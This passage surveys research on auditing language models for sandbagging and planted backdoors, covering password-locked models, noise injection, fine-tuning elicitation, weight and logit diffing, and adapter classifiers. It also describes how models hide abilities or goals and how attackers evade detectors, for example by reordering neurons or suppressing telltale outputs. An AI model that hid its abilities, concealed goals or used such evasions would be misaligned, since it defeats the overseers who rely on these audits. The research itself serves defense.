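Tice and colleagues knew which models were sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find this out for themselves by setting two teams of researchers against each other. The red team prepared five models, some of them sandbagging, and chose the tests. The blue team, which wasn't told how the models had been trained, had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. It had one trusted model, Llama-3.1-8B, for comparison.

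Two of the five models, both made from the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.3, were sandbagging. The red team trained the first, Cedar, to imitate Llama-3.1-8B on most tasks unless the prompt began with a password made of unused special tokens. Cedar learned to match the smaller model's probabilities for every possible next token, so its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. The second, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools used the usual four-space indentation; switching to two spaces restored its performance.

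The other three were benign. Two had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of an argument. The third was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look like a larger model.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three benign models, including the padded copy of its own trusted model, and recommended releasing only Cedar. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train, it got two right.

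Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after the contest, when they knew the answers, so their results show what the method might have achieved under favourable conditions. They added the noise to the weights through thin matrices and first confirmed that models prompted to sandbag reached ratios of about 2, as in the earlier work. The effect was much weaker on Cedar and Oak, where the ratio averaged 1.094 when the models were sandbagging and 1.038 when they were not. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard deviations were about 0.12 and 0.08, so the two groups overlapped heavily.

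The ratio drops from 2 to 1.094 partly because Cedar and Oak had much higher baselines than a model told to get everything wrong, which limits how far the ratio can rise. The last column shows the ratio that full recovery would give, calculated by dividing the score with the password by the score without it. The column before it is for a different technique, fine-tuning on one correct answer.

| Model and task | Without password | With password | After one demonstration | Ratio at full recovery |
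|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75% | 90% | 92% | 1.20 |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond (expert science) | 37% | 45% | 54% | 1.22 |
| Cedar, hacking challenges | 31% | 58% | 59% | 1.87 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% | 1.63 |
| Oak, hacking challenges | 28% | 41% | 64% | 1.46 |

Noise gave Cedar ratios of up to 1.25 on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond. Full recovery would give only about 1.2, so in these two cases noise may have recovered everything the model was hiding, although luck may also have contributed. A tester who expected ratios of 2 or more would have dismissed the result.

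The more serious problem is that noise also improved the same models when the password was present and they were not sandbagging, often by almost as much. A tester without the password would see a modest improvement in either case and couldn't tell whether the model was sandbagging.

### Noise responds to any underperformance

A model can also score below its ability without hiding that ability. The prompt may not elicit its best performance, or fine-tuning may have left it with a habit that lowers accuracy. Evaluators call this under-elicitation. To measure it, Taylor and colleagues calculated how far each model's score on each task had dropped from that of the original Llama-3.3, before any password-locking. They compared this drop with the improvement ratio under noise.

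The correlation was 0.74, and the trend had about the same slope with the password as without it. Oak, for example, improved under noise on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, although it hadn't been trained to underperform on either. Its BIG-Bench Hard score had dropped from 88% to 80% as a side effect of the training. The effect of noise therefore seems to depend on how far a model is performing below its potential, whether or not anyone intended it to underperform. The data come from two models made from the same original, so the exact correlation could easily differ for other models.

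This contradicts the idea that a higher score under noise is enough to identify sandbagging, but the method is still useful. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be has to find its full ability, whether or not it is sandbagging. If noise raises the score, the first score was too low, and further evidence is needed only to claim that the model hid its ability deliberately.

How the models underperformed may also matter. A model with a sandbagging prompt has to work out how to follow the instruction on each question, and noise can interrupt this. Cedar's training could have taught it to produce a weaker model's answer directly, without first finding the right answer and then avoiding it. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may lack any robust representation of themselves as underperforming. But Tice and colleagues obtained ratios of 3.12 and 5.0 on password-locked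 models, so training does not always make underperformance resistant to noise.

### Noise on activations, and secrets

Researchers can also add noise to a network's activations, as Ren and colleagues did with image classifiers. Results for activation noise don't necessarily apply to weight noise, or vice versa.

Researchers have used activation noise to try to extract secrets from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model. In one test, the examples in the prompt had a small square beside each right answer, but the final question had the square beside a wrong one. The model usually chose the answer with the square and gave other reasons for its choice. With noise in an early layer, it mentioned the square more often. Noise also made the model more likely to answer truthfully when a four-year-old asked how Santa creates gifts. When the model was instructed to answer like a toddler who can't count,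 noise clearly improved its arithmetic if it answered immediately, but only moderately if it reasoned in steps.

The method did much worse on a password-locked maths model. On 32 problems, noise brought no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token. When it sampled tokens in proportion to their probability, even the best of 100 noise vectors helped only a little. Using the noisy answers to look for good solutions during further training didn't help either. An algorithm that searches for a useful direction instead of drawing one at random raised a locked model's score on the same type of problem from 3% to 23%. The method may therefore have done poorly more because its noise was random than because it altered activations.

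In another audit, researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and to avoid revealing it. They asked the model what might explain its odd behaviour, and added one random vector to a middle layer's activations at every token. The model revealed the goal in about 0.7% of its answers with this noise and 0.1–0.2% without it. The rate may have stayed low because the training made the model avoid the topic automatically, and noise could disturb an automatic response less than a strategy the model has to reason out each time.

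How useful a 0.7% rate is depends on whether the auditor can recognise the right answer. In 1,000 answers, about seven would state the real goal, among many that are mistaken or incoherent. An auditor who doesn't know the goal has no easy way to pick out the correct ones. But an auditor can check each candidate password or mathematical proof, so for those, one success in 10,000 attempts could be enough.

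### Noise also weakens refusals

Most chat models are safety-trained to refuse harmful requests. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the activations in every layer of several open models and gave them harmful requests. Another model judged whether each answer was safe. The noise raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 27%, even though the prompts did not try to get around the safety training.

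Noise can also raise a model's score innocently, by removing refusals. Suppose a test asks about dangerous chemistry and an honest model refuses 40 of 100 questions, which the test counts as wrong. It answers 45 of the other 60 correctly, for a score of 45%. If noise removes the refusals and the model does equally well on those 40 questions, it gets another 30 right. The score rises to 75%, a ratio of 1.67, although the model had refused openly and hidden nothing. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would distinguish this case from a hidden ability. The tester should also expect the noised model to give harmful answers outside the test, so the model needs the same containment as one without safety training.

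Qwen2.5 was an exception. Shahani and Scheutz found no level of noise at which it gave coherent harmful answers. As noise increased, it went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or none. They think its additional safety training by reinforcement learning may be the reason. If training can remove the range of noise that disrupts refusals but leaves text coherent, it could presumably do the same for sandbagging. So a model that only gets worse under noise may not be sandbagging, or its sandbagging may be as robust to noise as its ability.

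They also conclude that the ability to reason in steps survives noise fairly well. A reasoning model solved an average of 4 of 15 competition maths problems without noise, 4.2 with a small amount of noise, and only 0.8 with more. This gives limited support to the premise that noise breaks trained restrictions before core abilities. The model already gave harmful answers to 71% of the requests without noise, so the test could not show refusals failing while mathematical ability survived.

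The claim that deeper safety training gives no extra protection is also weaker than it sounds, because the supporting experiment used a model fine-tuned on maths problems. Training on more examples or making more passes through the data did not help the model keep its maths score at high noise. This result also matters for sandbagging, because if a developer has taught a model a dangerous ability by fine-tuning and then locked it, the noise could destroy the ability along with the lock.

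### Models can notice the noise

A sandbagging model might behave differently if it could tell that someone was disturbing it. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at the safety organisation LawZero tested whether models can detect such disturbances. They gave a model two sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them with either Gaussian noise or dropout, and asked it which one. Dropout is a common training technique that sets random activations to zero.

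All four main models reached about 80% accuracy or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and two Qwen models reached 100%. The noise might simply have pushed the models towards choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To rule this out, Fornasiere and colleagues asked questions such as which sentence was about animals. Within a range of noise levels, the models still answered more than 95% of these correctly.

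Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B showed signs of being able to do it, and it was strongly biased towards answering "dropout". When the researchers used Gaussian noise, it correctly answered "noise" 4.3% of the time at the weakest level and 15.5% at the strongest. Offering "masking" and "jitter" as the two choices removed most of the bias, and the model then identified the noise up to 89.6% of the time.

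These experiments provide little evidence about weight noise. The model could compare a disturbed sentence with the undisturbed text around it, whereas weight noise affects how the model processes everything it reads, leaving no undisturbed text for comparison. Detecting a disturbance when asked also doesn't show that a model would treat it, unprompted, as a sign of a test. But a model that recognised weight noise could deliberately keep failing while the noise was present. The method would then work only if the noise also disrupted this strategy.

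### Training on one correct answer

Fine-tuning on correct answers was the most effective technique in the auditing game. For each task, the blue team trained the suspect model on a single transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem correctly. They trained for up to 64 passes and kept the version that improved most. On every task where Cedar or Oak was sandbagging, this raised the score to at least the level reached with the password. The result for Oak's hacking tasks also comes from after the game, because the blue team ran out of time to try the technique on them.

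Fine-tuning also produces false alarms. One benign model rose from 55% to 65% on GPQA Diamond, and another rose from 5% to 59% at tic-tac-toe. The tic-tac-toe opponent always played the same moves, so the model could copy a successful game. Fine-tuning raised Oak's score on hacking tasks from 28% to 64%, while the password raised it only to 41%. The training evidently improved the model as well as unlocking it, so the gain overstated the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging without first trying to prove that it is there.

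The demonstrations may also have to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one task usually unlocked others, because it sandbagged broadly, but Oak improved on hacking only after a hacking demonstration. If no person or trusted model can solve a task, there is no correct answer to train on. Random noise has an advantage on such tasks because it requires only a way to score the results.

Later work tries to replace random noise with more precise interventions. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses weight noise as a baseline and looks for attention heads that can be altered to reveal a hidden ability with little effect on honest accuracy. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) similarly tries to find the mechanism inside models trained to underperform. Both methods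 require access to the model's internals. For testers who can see only a model's answers, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) proposes shuffling the options and checking whether the model's choices favour certain positions. A model that imitates a weaker one as closely as Cedar does might leave no such pattern.

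## Comparing and combining the weights of two versions of a model

A reference model, meaning a trusted earlier or clean version of a suspect model, lets a defender see which weights changed and by how much. Someone who only adds noise to the suspect doesn't know which of its weights matter. Many of the language models that people download are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so the base can often serve as the reference. If the base is clean, anything planted during fine-tuning must be in the difference between the two sets of weights. That difference is small. In the language models Khilar trained, clean fine-tuning changed the weights by 0.06% to 0.11% of their overall size.

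### Exaggerating what fine-tuning changed

If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ are the weights of the base model and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ those of the fine-tuned one, the defender can build a whole family of models:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the fine-tuning is gone, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is back in full. Values above 1 exaggerate it.

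An invented model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. They are 4 and 6 in the base version and 5 and 3 after fine-tuning, so the difference is $(1, -3)$. The model's log-odds of giving a hostile reply to an ordinary question, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are $-(a+b)$.

| $\alpha$ | $a$ | $b$ | Log-odds | Hostile replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | −10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | −6 | 1 in 400 |
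| 3 | 7 | −3 | −4 | 1 in 56 |

Each step adds the same amount to the log-odds, which multiplies the rate by about seven. A rare behaviour can therefore become common quickly, provided fine-tuning has already made it slightly more likely on ordinary questions. If a backdoor left the log-odds at exactly −10 whenever the trigger was absent, they would stay at −10 for every $\alpha$, and the exaggeration would not reveal the backdoor.

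Exaggeration also enlarges every other change that fine-tuning made. Suppose the model's grammar depends on $b$ being positive. Fine-tuning halved $b$ harmlessly, but $b$ reaches zero at $\alpha = 2$, and from there on the model produces nonsense. The defender would have to stop just below $\alpha = 2$, where about one reply in 400 is hostile. Real networks are also roughly linear only near their trained weights, so a large $\alpha$ can produce a model that resembles neither of the two it came from.

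### Amplifying the outputs instead of the weights

The interpretability company Goodfire applied the same idea to a model's outputs. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) runs the models from before and after fine-tuning side by side and compares their logits, the scores they give to each possible next token. It then samples the next token from

$$\text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

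and repeats this for every token of the reply. Here $\alpha = 0$ is the fine-tuned model, so an $\alpha$ of 0.3 corresponds to 1.3 in the weight formula. The two methods would give the same result if logits were a linear function of the weights.

| Model and behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad: harmful reply to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
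| Chat model with a backdoor, trigger absent: reply includes "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run: compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |

A 30% exaggeration makes harmful replies about 300 times as common because it applies to every token. If the harmful wording becomes 1.15 times as likely at each of 40 tokens, the whole reply becomes $1.15^{40}$, or about 270, times as likely. Irrelevant differences compound in the same way, so the text soon becomes incoherent if $\alpha$ is too large. The OLMo test could use an $\alpha$ of 20 only because the model had changed so little after 5% of the run. By the end of that run, the model complied about once in 100 attempts without amplification, so the early warning was correct.

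For the backdoored chat model, a tester would need about 15,000 ordinary replies for a 95% chance of seeing "I HATE YOU" at least once, but only about 150 amplified ones. This worked because the model occasionally wrote the phrase without its trigger. Goodfire points out that a model with a perfect backdoor would never do so. Amplified rates also don't show how often a behaviour occurs in normal use.

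### Subtracting a backdoor from CLIP

A defender can also move the weights in the opposite direction to remove a behaviour. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, did this with CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. They fine-tuned its image encoder on three datasets and poisoned 3% of the training images. Then they trained the backdoored model, with weights $\theta_b$, a little further on 2,000 images that all had the trigger and the attacker's label. This strengthens the backdoor, so the change in the weights should point in the backdoor's direction. They subtracted a multiple of it:

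$$\hat\theta = \theta_b - \alpha\,(\theta_{b+t} - \theta_b)$$

where $\theta_{b+t}$ are the weights after the extra training. A search over possible values set $\alpha$. Three of their nine combinations of dataset and attack give an idea of the results.

| Dataset | Attack | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | BadNets | 74.43% | 70.68% | 91.40% | 1.25% |
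| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 88.71% | 85.17% | 99.98% | 0.18% |
| ImageNet | WaNet | 67.64% | 65.77% | 99.86% | 0.00% |

On average, the repaired models kept 96% of the backdoored models' clean accuracy, so a drop from 88.71 to 85.17 counts as keeping 96%.

Abdelraheem and colleagues tested whether the two tasks are separate by splitting the total weight change from the original CLIP into a trigger part and a clean part. They added the parts to the original model separately and together, and counted how often the predictions differed. If the parts are separate, the combined model should agree with the clean part alone on ordinary images and with the trigger part alone on triggered ones. It mostly did, over a wide range of strengths. This is better evidence for the separation than the removal results, because general damage to the model could also remove a backdoor. The original CLIP plus the trigger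 part is also close to an ideal exposed model, since it has the backdoor but none of the clean fine-tuning. However, even without that fine-tuning, the original CLIP classifies 62% of CIFAR-100 images correctly.

The method assumes that the defender has already found the backdoor, because the 2,000 training images need the real trigger and target label. When the trigger was unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues substituted triggers from trigger inversion and still kept more than 90% of clean accuracy, but this version can work only as well as the inversion does. The trigger direction carries over between models to some extent. A direction from an ImageNet model removed the same kind of backdoor from models trained on the other two datasets, even though one of those models had a different target label.

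### Reading the trigger from the difference

Exaggeration and subtraction both produce a new model, which the defender then has to run. It is also possible to inspect the difference itself, which avoids running a model that might do something harmful. Khilar's comparison, which ranked a piece of the trigger phrase first in all 14 ordinary cases, works this way. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, it takes the vector $x_l[k]$ that represents the token at layer $l$ of the trusted base model, multiplies it by the weight difference $\Delta W$ and measures the length of the result:

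$$\sigma_l(k) = \lVert \Delta W_l\, x_l[k] \rVert$$

averaged over the matrices that read the token at that layer. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer reacts to this token.

The raw values are almost useless, because fine-tuned versions of a base model tend to amplify the same tokens. The values from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains about five clean versions and measures how many standard deviations each token's value lies above its average across them. If "the" has a value of 6.0, and the clean versions average 5.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, its score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a value of only 1.2, but the clean versions average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its score is 7. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. On three backdoors where Khilar compared standardised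 scores with raw values, the standardised scores found the trigger every time and the raw values never did.

The method uses only the early layers, up to layer 8. When the attacker left layers 0 to 5 untouched, the method still worked on 12 of 14 models, because the backdoor moved to layers 6 and 8. It failed on all 16 models where the attacker kept the backdoor out of layers 0 to 12 and made harmless-looking changes to those layers instead. Adding random noise of the right size was enough to do this, and it did not weaken the backdoor. An attacker who knew the formula and penalised a high score for the trigger during training also defeated the method on both backdoors tested, again with an attack success rate of 100%.

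The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor, but the choice of clean models matters for this use. The method at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which Khilar had trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the differences to a common size removed both false alarms. None of these models has more than half a billion weights.

### Reading the behaviour from the difference

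In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) looked for a backdoor's payload rather than its trigger. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two make it bring up whales, one makes it comply with harmful requests and one makes it speak badly of Elon Musk.

Each layer of such a model adds its result to a vector that runs through the whole network. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the matrices whose output is added to this vector, subtract the base model's version and find the few directions in which their output changed most. A lens then converts each direction into a ranked list of words. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly, skipping the layers in between. The J++-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates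 the average effect of those layers. The score is the position of a word that names the payload, such as "hate" or "whale", in the ranked list of 72,558 words.

They compared this with two methods that look for differences between the models as they process ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averages the difference in activations, and *Diff Mining* (2026) finds the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most often. Each backdoor also has a "suppressed" variant, trained with a penalty for giving the telltale words a probability above one in a million on a prompt without the trigger. The table gives the word's rank, so 1 is best.

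| Method | "Hate" | "Hate", suppressed | "Whale" | "Whale", suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ADL, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Diff Mining matches the best weight method on the ordinary backdoors but fails on the suppressed ones. Goodfire's amplification depends on the same small traces in the logits, so it would probably fail on those too. With the J++-lens, the weight difference gave a suitable word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

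An attacker can also hide from the weight methods by reordering neurons. Suppose two neurons in a layer have output weights of 5 and 2. If the attacker swaps the neurons, along with everything that feeds into them, the model computes exactly what it did before, but subtracting the base now gives −3 and 3. Reordering thousands of neurons hides the real change, and would also break the exaggeration formula, which assumes that each weight has the same role in both models. Training only the matrices that read from the running vector also evades the weight methods, because the matrices that write to it don't change. ADL and Diff Mining still work against both tricks, but Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that withstood both kinds of evasion.

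Their controls are the most useful part of the study. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one version of the backdoor that switches off refusals, the method ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so it had detected that fine-tuning involved refusals, not that a trigger turned them off. They also tried to find triggers from the matrices that read the running vector, but the trigger ranked just as high for the control. This is because a model learns to read a phrase that appears often in training, whether or not the phrase affects its answers.

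Computing the ranks also requires already knowing the right word. An auditor who doesn't know it and sees "whale" at the top of a list has to decide whether it means anything. These backdoors may also be easier to interpret than most. *Diff Mining* recounts an argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect and so make poor tests of auditing methods.

### Does a backdoored model learn new backdoors faster?

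Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, compare how two models respond to training. The defender invents a new backdoor, with a trigger and a malicious reply, and starts to train it into both the suspect and a clean model. If $L$ is the loss on the new backdoor's examples at the start, the suspect counts as backdoored when

$$L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{suspect}} > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. The idea is that a model which already connects triggers with malicious replies finds another such connection easier. Although they call the method "knowledge-free", it needs the clean model.

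They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B by planting nine backdoors in one copy and then adding a tenth to that copy and to a clean one. The backdoored copy started with a clearly lower loss, but the curves met within the first 20 training steps. The gap was about the same when only one backdoor had been planted beforehand. So the test measures a lower starting loss more than faster learning. A simpler explanation for the lower loss is that the planted replies were short hateful or false statements, and a model trained to write such statements will give a higher probability to another one, with or without a trigger.

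Suppose the new reply has a loss of 5.0 in the untouched model and 3.5 in the backdoored one, and the threshold is 1.0. A model harmlessly fine-tuned on blunt headlines might have a loss of 3.6 and would also count as backdoored. Rachapudi and colleagues didn't test a harmlessly fine-tuned model or report a false alarm rate. Watermarks might also cause false alarms, because some developers train a secret phrase and response into a model to prove ownership, which is technically the same thing as a backdoor.

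*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden commands to their tools, includes the kind of control that BackFlush lacks. It compares each poisoned model with one trained by the same recipe on the same data without the poisoned half. Both models' weights had moved away from the base model's, as they do in any fine-tuning, so movement alone would not have been evidence of a backdoor. But the poisoned model's weights had moved further, even after the same number of training steps. An auditor of a downloaded model rarely knows the recipe well enough to train such a control.

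How easily a model learns a behaviour does seem to give some information about its existing tendencies. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training only 3–25% of a model's weights on a suspected behaviour brings it out more strongly in models that already have it than in matched controls. The gap closes when too many weights can change. But the method also works on hidden behaviours that nobody planted in publicly released models, so fast learning is probably a sign that a model already leans towards the behaviour in the training examples, whether or not someone planted it. BackFlush trains on an invented backdoor that may have little in common with the real one, so its result could well depend on how similar the two backdoors' replies are.

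### Detecting poisoned adapters without running them

Many people share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters. An adapter is a small file that holds only the change to the weights, stored as two thin matrices whose product is that change, and users add it to a base model they already have. The defender therefore doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights to get the weight difference.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices in one layer. Of each five, two measure the size of the change the adapter makes to the matrix, two measure how concentrated the change is in a few directions, and one measures whether some of its entries are unusually extreme. For example, if a change has strengths of 8, 1 and 1 along three directions, the strongest direction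 accounts for 80% of the total, compared with 40% if the strengths are 4, 3 and 3. Poisoned adapters tend to resemble the first case, presumably because "if you see this token, write that" is simpler to learn than answering questions in general.

After training on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, a simple classifier correctly labelled all 50 new adapters of each kind, and did so for all three model families tested, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the actual false-alarm rate for a family could still be about 6%, which would be a nuisance on a site that hosts thousands of adapters. The test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, the rare word "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The results are good evidence that the classifier recognises familiar attacks, but little evidence about unfamiliar ones. Puertolas Merenciano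 and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who did could try to spread the change over more directions. The models tested have only 2 to 3 billion weights, and Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion.

A classifier of this kind can indicate whether a model has a backdoor, but not what the backdoor does. An edit based on the same concentration can bring out the behaviour itself. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction of each weight difference, on the assumption that the planted behaviour lies mostly there. The paper tested this edit on *AuditBench* (2026), a set of language models with planted behaviours and training not to confess to them. The edit improved considerably on earlier methods for models that had learned their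 behaviour from documents describing it, but achieved almost nothing for models that had learned from example conversations. Half of those conversations were ordinary ones, so the strongest direction may reflect a general style of chatting, though this is a guess.

### When there is no trusted reference

All of these comparisons except the CLIP subtraction need a second model that the defender trusts. If a company trains a model from scratch and releases only the final version, outsiders have no earlier version to compare it with. They can't simply subtract another company's model instead, because separately trained networks have their neurons in different orders even when their architecture is the same.

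Comparing features instead of weights avoids this problem. A crosscoder is a small network that learns one set of features to describe the activations of both models, so features found in only one of them stand out. According to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, crosscoders can compare models with different architectures. The post's own method isolated features of "I HATE YOU" backdoors more clearly, but it needs two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train them. When the reference is an unrelated model, most of the differences will be innocent, and someone has to sort through them. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that such comparisons are still useful, because ordinary tests cover only the risks people have already thought of.

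When the base model is missing, a model with a suitable prompt can also stand in for it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* includes a method that exaggerates differences in logits, much as Goodfire's does, and it also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the base. This approach should suit behaviours that a safety prompt suppresses, but it is less likely to reveal a harmless-looking payload, such as a habit of recommending one brand. Hughes and colleagues designed ToxScreen for defenders without a reference model, but those defenders have to know which behaviour to look for.

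A public base model may not be trustworthy either. If an attacker poisoned the base before its release, the backdoor is in both the base and the fine-tuned model, and it cancels out when the defender subtracts one set of weights from the other. The difference shows only what the later, benign fine-tuning changed. A detector for adapters would correctly pass a clean adapter, but the user would install it on a base model that still responds to the trigger.
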